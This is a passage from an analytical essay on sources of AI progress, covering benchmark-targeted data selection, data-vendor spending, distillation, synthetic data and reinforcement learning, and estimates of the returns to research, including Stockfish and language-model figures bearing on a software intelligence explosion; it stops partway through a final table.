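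### Selecting text for the test

Mizrahi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when developers select training text for its similarity to test questions. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking, converts the questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It ranks the documents by similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank. The researchers then train a fast classifier to predict which documents score in the top 10% and use it to sort the rest of the pool. The questions come from the tests' training sets, and using the real test questions instead made almost no difference.

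The table shows each selection's compute-equivalent gain over the full DCLM-RefinedWeb dataset, averaged over the range of accuracies that both datasets reach. Each selection keeps the top 10% of tokens.

| Selection | Ten standard tests | ARC-Easy | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 2.6× | 10.2× | 1.0× | 1.7× |
| Similar to 39 other tests | 3.1× | 13.5× | 0.5× | 1.5× |
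| Similar to the ten tests | 4.7× | 17.9× | 9.7× | 1.9× |

Choosing text close to the tests raised the average gain from 3.1× to 4.7×. On PIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks, changing the target turned a twofold loss into a nearly tenfold gain. The same corpus can have the same effect as 18 times the compute on one test but less than twice the compute on another.

The extra gain didn't carry over to other abilities. Mizrahi and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and evaluated them on the 39 other tests. The model trained on text selected to match the ten standard tests averaged 44.2%, the same as the model trained without selection. The DCLM-Baseline model averaged 46.3%. On Nemotron-CC, the targeted model beat the unfiltered one by 3.5 points but again scored below DCLM-Baseline.

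Most developers don't target tests this openly, but they get a similar result by trying filters and keeping the ones that score well. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline came from this kind of search. So did the selection of Ultra-FineWeb, which is one reason to suspect that Patel and Han's 12.0× is partly specific to their tests.

### From small models to the frontier

Mizrahi and colleagues' larger runs also give some idea of how quickly the benefit of a fixed filter fades. With 140 billion training tokens, the DCLM-Baseline filter raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on the ten tests by 5.0 points. With ten times as many tokens, the gain was 1.5 points. Some of this decline comes from MMLU, on which the unfiltered model still scored close to chance after the shorter run. Without MMLU, the gain fell from 2.7 points to 0.8. Both runs had enough filtered text.

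The filter's gain in points falls faster than its gain in compute, because scores rise more slowly late in training. If we draw straight lines between the scores at the two training lengths, the compute gain is about 4.8× near the shorter run and 2.5× near the longer one. Real curves bend, which would bring the two numbers closer together. The filter was still saving compute at 6 × 10²² FLOP, though probably less than before. Developers can also loosen the filter as they scale up, so the gain from well-chosen text should fall more slowly than the gain from any single corpus.

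OpenWebText's small size could instead make the measured gain grow with compute. Its 9 billion tokens were enough at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a run of 10²³ FLOP that needs 430 billion tokens would have to go through them about 48 times. The gain from 2025 data over OpenWebText could then be far more than 12×, mostly because there is more 2025 data. Anyone comparing the two at frontier scale would have to specify whether the older corpus may grow, for example by applying its 2019 selection rule to a larger crawl.

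Data's share of progress also depends on how the gain from training recipes changes as compute grows, and some architectural gains grow with compute. If the gain from text fell from 12.0× to 6× at the frontier while the gain from recipes rose from 3.7× to 10×, and the two gains were independent, data's share on a logarithmic scale would drop from 66% to 44%. No published experiment of the same design has measured either gain at the frontier, and public corpora are an even weaker guide because leading developers use synthetic data. I would not be surprised if data's share at the frontier were above or below one half.

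Patel and Han's models could narrow this down a little, since they cover compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the gain from newer text is already falling across that range, 12.0× is probably too high for larger runs that have enough text of both kinds.

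## Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning: the evidence from practice

For the largest models, outsiders have to rely on what developers buy, how they train, and what people in the field say. This evidence is weaker than experimental evidence, but it covers kinds of data that Patel and Han left out, including text written by other models, answers written by paid experts, and problems used in reinforcement learning.

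### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He thinks a large fraction of what they have called algorithmic progress in recent years is really data progress. He is fairly sure of this from experience, but admits that without detailed evidence it is "theoretically just vibes". His premises have quite different kinds of support:

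| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| Few recent algorithms had a massive effect | Experience in the field |
| A GPT-4-sized model trained on GPT-3's data would do much worse on all benchmarks, even with as much text as GPT-4 had | Thought experiment |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) far outperforms Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with a nearly identical architecture and training setup | Comparison of published models |
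| Models such as Microsoft's Phi series improved substantially at a fixed size and compute | Published models |
| AI companies spend heavily on human-made data | Revenue of about $1 billion each at two vendors, Scale AI and Surge AI |
| This spending grows about as fast as spending on compute, 3–4× per year | Guess |

The argument depends most on the first premise. If algorithms had also improved a lot, the other premises would show only that data improved too. Millidge's main exceptions are reinforcement learning with checkable answers and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses carefully chosen text. He says both depend vitally on their datasets. He considers QK-norm and Muon, a newer optimizer, minor by comparison. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations fit this view, since no single change they tested saved as much as a factor of 2.

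Millidge's best evidence from real models is the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2, but it isn't controlled. Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which counts as compute, and with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Millidge claims that Llama 2 would need orders of magnitude more compute to catch up, even with an infinite supply of the kind of text it was trained on, but nobody has measured this.

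He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages and would probably still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better. If he is right, part of the gain from data is specific to the skills that people test.

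The gain may still be important. A commenter on a forum repost of Beren's essay says AI companies find a valuable skill that models lack, build training data for it, and include the data in the next large run. The commenter thinks this could automate most jobs within a decade or so. Claude also got better at Pokémon, apparently without training on it, so some skills carry over. Outsiders can't easily estimate how far they carry over because companies say little about their training data.

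Millidge proposed testing his claim by training models on each combination of 2022 and 2025 recipes and datasets, with compute held fixed, and said he would bet heavily on the datasets mattering more. Patel and Han later ran a similar experiment on small models. They found that the gain from data was about twice the gain from recipes on a logarithmic scale, a smaller gap than Millidge's essay suggests.

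### What companies spend on data

Spending has grown since Millidge wrote. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training examples, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of this came from foundation model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. In June, Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion.

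Figures for the older vendors are less consistent. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, while *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, cites a reported $870 million for Scale and more than $1 billion for Surge.

Companies also buy reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is a piece of simulated software, such as a copy of a shopping site, in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the result. Building one takes a lot of routine software engineering, which is why companies outsource much of it, according to SemiAnalysis. Reliable totals for this spending are hard to find:

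- Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to *Silicon Valley Drives $1B Surge in AI Training Environments*, which relays a 2025 report. This was a plan under discussion and may not match what Anthropic spent.
- The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The estimate doesn't separate environments from other data.
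- A recording of a person using an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a recording of a complete work process for about 10,000 yuan. These prices come from 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

Compute still costs much more than data. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Mercor's revenue from all its customers was about a tenth of that $5.93 billion. Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8-fold in a year, while Mercor's revenue grew 1.7-fold. This doesn't support Millidge's guess that spending on compute and spending on data grow equally fast, though Mercor is only one vendor and its growth sped up during 2026.

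Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data almost certainly improves the best models, because companies would not otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on it. This spending is good evidence that better data helps, but little evidence of how much. A company could pay $100 million for data that cuts the compute it needs by a factor of 1.2 or by a factor of 5.

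The buyers may not have known either. Huxiu reports that developers have started calculating the return on the data they buy and running ablations on it, and have blacklisted some suppliers after finding their data was messy. If developers published those ablations, the results would be some of the best evidence on the value of data at the frontier.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher generates or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information because they also show which alternatives were nearly as likely.

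DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency.

However, the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which there would have been nothing to distill. If BERT cost 100 units, DistilBERT cost 3 more, for a total of 103. A developer that makes n students from one teacher spends

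3 + 100/n

units per student, or 13 units each for ten students. The 3 is the right number for a developer that already has the teacher and wants to know what one more model will cost. It's the wrong number for the compute that the field needed to produce a model this good.

Even without counting the teacher's compute, 33-fold is too high as a compute-equivalent gain. That measure compares the compute two methods need to reach the same performance, and training an ordinary BERT-style model to 97% of BERT's performance would have taken less than 100 units.

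Running the teacher also takes compute. Under the usual approximation, a model does about two operations per parameter to predict a token and six to train on one. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, generating each token takes about 20 operations for every 6 used to train the student on it once, or more than three times as much compute.

Distillation doesn't by itself raise the frontier. Suppose the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation might reproduce most of its abilities with 10²⁴ FLOP, but it wouldn't get more ability out of 10²⁵. Studies that track the least compute needed for a fixed score would record a large gain, even though the best available model hadn't improved. Ho thinks there's some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5, so distillation may
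 contribute to frontier models too. But it probably can't explain all of the estimates of rapid progress, since Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation is a one-time gain, because once every small model is distilled, small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep lowering the cost of a given ability. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer frontier model might match the benchmark scores of a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one. He thinks this is the main reason the price of running a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold per year. If so, the continuing savings come from whatever improved the models being distilled.

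### Synthetic data as data, algorithm or compute

Synthetic data is any training data that a model generates, including rewritten web pages, invented textbook chapters and worked solutions. Unlike plain distillation, it can produce a student that is better than its teacher if something filters the outputs. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts at each problem, at least one will be right for 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the problems. A developer who can check the answers can keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. (Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the true figure would be lower.)

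Byrnes counts the resulting improvement as data progress. A commenter objected that synthetic data gets better because algorithms do, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from games against itself. Most people would call AlphaGo Zero an algorithmic advance, although the algorithm worked by producing better training data. The improvement could also be credited to compute, since generating the games or solutions takes a lot of it.

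This disagreement is about definitions, so no experiment can settle it. Researchers can still avoid the worst confusion by stating which category they count synthetic data in and by adding the compute used to generate it to the training total. If they leave that compute out, a developer that uses half its compute to generate text and half to train on it will seem to have doubled its efficiency.

### Why reinforcement learning resists the split

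Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has produced much of the recent improvement in models' mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't work without problems and checkers. The problems are also worth little without reinforcement learning, because adding a question and its bare final answer to the pretraining text doesn't show the model how to reach the answer. Ho and another Epoch AI researcher estimated that early reasoning models gained roughly 10× in efficiency on two tests of science and mathematics. If the method and the problems each do nothing alone, whichever is added second gets credit for the whole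 10×. The Shapley rule gives each of them √10, or about 3.2×, but it would give the same equal split for any method and set of problems that only work together.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model, because training gets no useful signal from a problem the model never solves. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds on one attempt in 10,000, the chance is 0.6%. Millidge describes the arrival of reinforcement learning as substantially a data breakthrough as well, because models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. So part of the gain also depends on the compute and text used in pretraining.

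Later improvements are easier to divide between algorithms and data, because once a working method and a set of problems exist, researchers can hold one fixed and change the other. Ho cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. A developer could also keep the algorithm and double the number of environments. These experiments would show whether to spend next on algorithms or environments, even though they can't divide the credit for the original invention.

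### How little anyone knows about post-training

Ho's list of estimates for Epoch AI includes only three for post-training:

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | Usually 5× to 30× for a single technique | Rough calculation |
| Anthropic's safety policy | 3× per year | Informal, with no reasoning given |
| Ho and Berg, 2025 | About 10× from early reasoning models | Lines on a graph |

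Only Anthropic's figure is a yearly rate, and the company doesn't explain it. The others are one-time gains on particular tests, so outsiders have no reliable trend to use. This is a serious gap because the most expensive human-made data goes into post-training. If data accounts for most of the gains there, its share of recent progress could be well above what pretraining experiments show.

### Byrnes's account

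Byrnes revised his post heavily in February 2026 after criticism of the first version. He says he wrote it quickly and has no experience training language models, but the post is a useful attempt to distinguish several things people call algorithmic progress.

| Source of progress | Examples | Byrnes's view of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizer | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the well-tuned Transformer |
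| Longer context | Attention methods that need less memory | Very important, but unknown |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Sometimes large, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, distillation, filtering | Important, but unknown |
| New kinds of training | Reinforcement learning, images | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

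The 10× figure combines a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of perhaps 2 for everything they left out.

This is hard to square with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× per year, which over seven years would compound to 16,000×. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who counts the new chips as extra compute has already included it. (Amodei was describing the current rate, as a commenter pointed out, and progress may have been slower in 2018.)

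Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests this reduction might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from better data.

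These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes didn't measure any of the software ones, so they show only that his account is possible. His 8× and 5× are fairly close to Patel and Han's separate gains for data and recipes. But he multiplies his two factors, while Patel and Han's joint gain was only about a third of the product of their separate gains. If the gains in nanochat overlap in the same way, his breakdown leaves much of the saving unexplained.

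### The HellaSwag comparison

The most detailed reply to Byrnes, a comment written largely with Claude, claims that public evidence contradicts him. It lists more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and puts the gain from Muon alone at about 2×. One of those researchers answered that these inventions fall outside the period their paper covers, which ends in mid-2023. A long list also doesn't establish a large total, because forty independent improvements would multiply to 7× at 5% each but to almost 1,500× at 20% each. Some of the techniques, such as having a language model rephrase the training text, are arguably improvements in data.

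The reply's more interesting evidence is a comparison of three model families on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The families are Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, and Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, which two other groups released in 2023. Each family uses one recipe across several sizes. According to the reply, Gopher reaches the same scores as the other two with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it followed the wasteful Kaplan rule. None of the three used distillation, data aimed at benchmarks, or paid contractors.

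The comparison shows that large differences in efficiency can arise without synthetic or purchased data. Algorithms may not be the cause, though, because Gopher was also trained on different text. Byrnes points out that DeepMind's collection contained about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, the public corpus used to train the other two families, and far more news. The reply's author found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would obviously explain the gap.

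Byrnes thinks the comparison slightly favors data, which seems right, but the evidence is weak. The 20-fold difference in books overstates how much the models' training text differed. Gopher took 27% of its training text from books, and books make up about an eighth of the Pile, so Gopher's share was only about twice as high. DeepMind may also have had better settings that it never described. HellaSwag is only one test, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that the value of a given selection of text varies widely between tests.

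Gopher is also the oldest of the three, so progress over time can't explain its advantage. The advantage is a difference between developers, and Mertens and colleagues found that differences of this size are common. To find the cause, someone could train a model on the Pile using Gopher's recipe, as far as DeepMind published it. If the tenfold advantage disappeared, Gopher's training text would be the likely explanation. If most of it remained, Byrnes's limit of 10× for learning algorithms since 2018 would look too low.

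## Estimating the returns to research from inputs and outputs

Software progress takes research, whether it comes from better data or better algorithms. Making training three times as efficient in a year is a high return if the number of researchers grew by 10%, and a low one if it grew tenfold. Economists call this relation the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. If r is 2, doubling the input eventually quadruples efficiency, while if r is 0.5, the input has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

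Estimating r requires records of efficiency and effort. In AI both records are poor, and estimates of r for language models fall on either side of 1, the value that matters most to forecasters.

### The Jones law of motion

Nearly all estimates of r rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research raises a whole economy's productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well, and write it as

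(1/A)·(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ

A is efficiency. If developers in 2025 need a third of the compute they needed in 2024 for the same result, A has tripled. The left side is the growth rate of A, which is its change per year as a fraction of its current level. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how much more research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers makes efficiency grow twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, it makes efficiency grow only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as the easy ideas run out. With β = 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the same number of researchers can make it grow only 71% as fast as before.

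Efficiency can still grow steadily if the input rises just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The growth rate on the left is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and so must its logarithm:

ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln I = constant

Differentiating with respect to time turns ln A into the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, and ln I into the growth rate of input, g_I. The constants drop out:

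−β·g_A + λ·g_I = 0

Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

So in steady growth, anyone who knows the two growth rates can calculate r without knowing λ or β. If efficiency grows by 40% a year while research input grows by 20%, r is 2.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers what happens when AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c. Let A measure how much research work they get out of each unit of compute. The research input is then I = c·A, and the law becomes

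(1/A)·(dA/dt) = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether efficiency growth speeds up or slows down. If λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. If r < 1, progress continues but slows down. If r = 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate.

If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. Because the durations shrink geometrically, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight times the duration of the first, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite on a finite date. Some limit would stop it earlier in reality, but the speedup before then could be very large. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

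The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β. A field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 has the same r as one with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, but each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7% in the first field and 15% in the second.

The threshold is exact only if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, but most estimates for AI measure how efficiently they train. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in an essay for Epoch AI, note that a threshold of 1 then requires the effective number of AI researchers to rise in proportion to effective training compute, whether the models become more numerous or smarter. That proportionality may not hold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and running models. The derivation also assumes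 that research requires only thinking. If research also requires experiments on a fixed stock of compute, the same r supports a much weaker feedback.

People still do much of the research, so full automation is hypothetical. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the period before it. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate the effect since coding agents appeared at about 9% per point, based on the speedups that AI engineers report. This is a rough estimate, and they think the effect has been increasing.

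### Four ways to estimate r

The law has three unknown constants. Each interval over which a researcher knows both the progress and the input gives one equation, so finding all three constants takes at least three intervals, or four readings of A. Real progress is noisy, which raises the requirement further. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods that suit different amounts of data:

| Method | How it works | What it needs |
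|---|---|---|
| Naive | Divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input | Two average growth rates |
| Linear regression | Relates the logarithm of the growth rate to the logarithms of efficiency and input | Frequent data, with efficiency rising in every interval |
| Maximum likelihood | Adds random noise to the law and finds the constants that make the record most probable | Plenty of data and a realistic model of the noise |
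| Bayesian inference | Starts from a wide range of values for each constant and narrows it using whatever data exist | As little as one growth rate, plus defensible starting assumptions |

The naive method uses the formula for steady growth, so it can go badly wrong when growth isn't steady. When a young field has a constant number of researchers, they find the easy improvements, so efficiency rises quickly even though the input isn't growing. The method then divides a positive growth rate by zero, which gives an infinite r. If the number of researchers grows slowly, the estimate is finite but still too high, because the method credits the growth in effort with improvements that constant effort would also have found. The error is small if λ is large and the input rises throughout, since recent effort then far outweighs earlier effort.

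Regression avoids this by taking logarithms of the law itself:

ln(growth rate of A) ≈ ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln I

This method fails if efficiency ever stalls or falls, because growth is then zero or negative and has no logarithm. It also struggles when efficiency and input rise together, because few observations then separate the effect of more effort from the effect of greater difficulty. If the logarithms of efficiency and input have a correlation of ρ, then n observations are only as useful for estimating λ and β separately as n(1 − ρ²) observations would be with no correlation. For the American economy, Erdil and colleagues find a correlation of 0.974, which reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three. The correlation affects estimates of the ratio r much less than separate estimates of λ and β.

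Maximum likelihood makes the best use of a long record, but only if the model assumes a suitable distribution of noise. If the model allows only small random fluctuations, a sudden breakthrough is nearly impossible under it, and fitting the breakthrough distorts the estimated constants. Bayesian inference gives almost the same answer as maximum likelihood when data are plentiful, but its answer depends on the researcher's initial assumptions when data are scarce.

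### The chess engine Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess program, has by far the best record of research inputs and outputs. For each improved version they release, its developers measure the gain in playing strength in Elo, the rating scale of competitive chess. By their measurements, doubling the compute adds about 99 Elo points, so a version that is 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests the project runs each day on proposed changes. The data cover 2013 to 2024 and include 255 readings of efficiency.

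They fitted the law by maximum likelihood, with a noise model that allows sudden jumps, because Stockfish made one in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The results were:

| Constant | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate is just below the threshold of 1, by only a little more than one standard error, so it is weak evidence against runaway growth in a field like this one. Stockfish also has the advantage that its efficiency is measured in running time, as the threshold requires.

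Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the naive method of dividing one by the other gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. According to the fit, efficiency was still growing faster than its long-run rate. If testing kept growing at 23% a year, efficiency growth should eventually slow to about 0.825 times that, or 19% a year.

Even here the evidence that effort matters is fairly thin. Erdil and colleagues compared the fitted law with a version in which λ is zero, so that research input has no effect. A statistical test favored the full version, with a p-value of about 0.004. They also fitted both versions to the first 80% of the record and tested them on the rest, which was about 16 times as probable under the full version. That is a modest advantage for 11 years of detailed records. The developers may also test more when they have promising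 ideas, in which case some of the apparent effect of testing on progress is reverse causation.

### Fields with a single growth rate

Other areas of software have nothing like this. Erdil and colleagues found four with a published estimate of average progress, and used that one growth rate as their only evidence about each area's output. They measured input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

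| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Naive r | Bayesian median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The reinforcement learning figure measures how few attempts a system needs to learn a task. SAT solvers search for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

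All four medians are above 1, but a high r doesn't mean fast progress. Vision improved much faster than SAT solving, yet has a lower r because the number of authors in vision nearly doubled each year. The naive figure for SAT solvers implies that the number of authors in that field grew by only about 8% a year. When a field grows this slowly, a small error in counting its authors could change its r a lot.

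The output figure for SAT solvers is also weaker than it looks, because nobody measured the two-year doubling time directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years and a paper whose abstract says that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware.

When three constants and the size of the noise are estimated from one growth rate, the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β very wide prior distributions, each with a median of 1, so the 90% interval for r ran from 0.027 to 37.5 before they used any data. Using a single observed growth rate, they narrowed the interval for vision to between 0.82 and 2.42, largely because they also assumed that efficiency and input typically grow exponentially together. Under that assumption, r must be close to the ratio of the growth rates, and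 the Bayesian medians are only 1% to 29% below the naive figures. They warn that this choice matters a lot when there is only one observation.

Stockfish shows why this is a problem. If only its average growth rates had survived, and not its daily records, the same method would probably have given an r closer to 2.4 than to 0.83. The estimates for the other fields might contain errors of the same size, and we couldn't detect them from the data. The median estimates of λ are also above 1 in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope the ratio is still about right.

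Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish than to the other four fields. That seems right, although a chess engine is a much narrower project than a language model, and its developers may run out of ideas sooner.

### Comparison with the whole economy

Economists have estimated r for the United States, with productivity as the output and the number of researchers as the input. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put it at about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, in which productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a naive r of 0.27. Their maximum likelihood fit gives about 0.25.

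With returns of 0.25, doubling productivity takes four doublings of research input, or 16 times as much research. With Stockfish's 0.825, doubling efficiency takes about 2.3 times as much. Returns therefore seem to diminish much more slowly in software research than in research in general.

The threshold of r = 1 assumes a fixed stock of compute. An economy can invest its extra output in more machines and computers, which then produce more research, so a different threshold applies to it. In a simple model where capital does the research, growth becomes explosive if r + α > 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. With an r of 0.25, α would have to exceed 0.75.

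The low figure for the economy is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility (p = 0.13) that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly smoothly, so a steady upward trend explains productivity almost as well as research does. Erdil and colleagues report that this problem is common, and that often no available measure of input fits significantly better than no input at all. They don't claim that research is useless, but the belief that more research caused the growth has to rest on other reasons.

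### Two estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models in two ways, with very different results.

The input is a count of papers tagged as both natural language processing and deep learning. This count is a proxy for the number of researchers, and it gives more weight to productive ones. The Bayesian procedure is the same as before, again with a single average rate of progress as the output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the result as 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. This is the highest central estimate among the AI fields, and the entire interval is above the threshold.

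This would be fairly strong evidence for a software intelligence explosion if papers were a good measure of the work that goes into a modern language model, but they are a poor one. Much of that work is training and testing models inside companies, which publish little of it. The count also misses research in other fields that language models later benefited from.

For the other estimate, Ho and Whitfill used the staff and compute of one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. They assumed that efficiency was growing at a constant rate, so that the formula for steady growth applies. Research input now has two parts, which they combined in a weighted average:

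r = g_A / (ε·g_K + (1 − ε)·g_L)

g_K is the growth rate of compute, g_L that of staff, and ε the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1%. All the rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means that a quantity multiplies by e^1.1, or about 3, each year.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Yearly multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, g_A | 1.1 | 3.0× | Estimates of progress in training efficiency |
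| Compute, g_K | 1.3 | 3.7× | OpenAI's yearly spending on compute |
| Staff, g_L | 0.85 | 2.3× | OpenAI's staff counts |

Ho and Whitfill estimate the weight ε from OpenAI's budget. A sensible company splits its spending so that the last dollar spent on staff produces as much progress as the last dollar spent on compute. In a competitive market, compute's share of the budget then equals ε. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives compute a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader range of research costs, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill set ε to the average, 0.67.

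Research input therefore grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15

and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

This is half the estimate from papers. Both calculations appear to use a similar rate of software progress, so most of the difference must come from the input. If the naive ratio is a fair guide, an r of 1.89 corresponds to papers growing about 1.8-fold a year, while OpenAI's combined input grew about 3.2-fold. Neither series measures the effort behind language models as a whole, and the choice between them determines whether r is above or below the threshold.

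The exact weight on compute matters much less. A weight of 59% instead of 67% gives an r of 0.99, and a weight of 75% gives 0.93. But the estimate is so close to the threshold that even small changes can cross it. Ho and Whitfill mention that AI companies are almost doubling their staff each year. Using a doubling instead of OpenAI's 2.3-fold growth would raise r to 1.00.

The inputs also cover only OpenAI's staff and compute, while the output is an efficiency estimate for language models in general. The size of the 1.1 rate suggests that it comes from the record of published models that Ho and colleagues analyzed. If so, it also mostly describes an earlier period, because that record ends in 2023.

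### How the answer depends on the rate of progress

The assumed rate of software progress affects r far more than these details. Keeping OpenAI's inputs the same and changing only the yearly saving in training compute gives:

| Yearly saving | g_A | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 3× | 1.10 | 0.96 |
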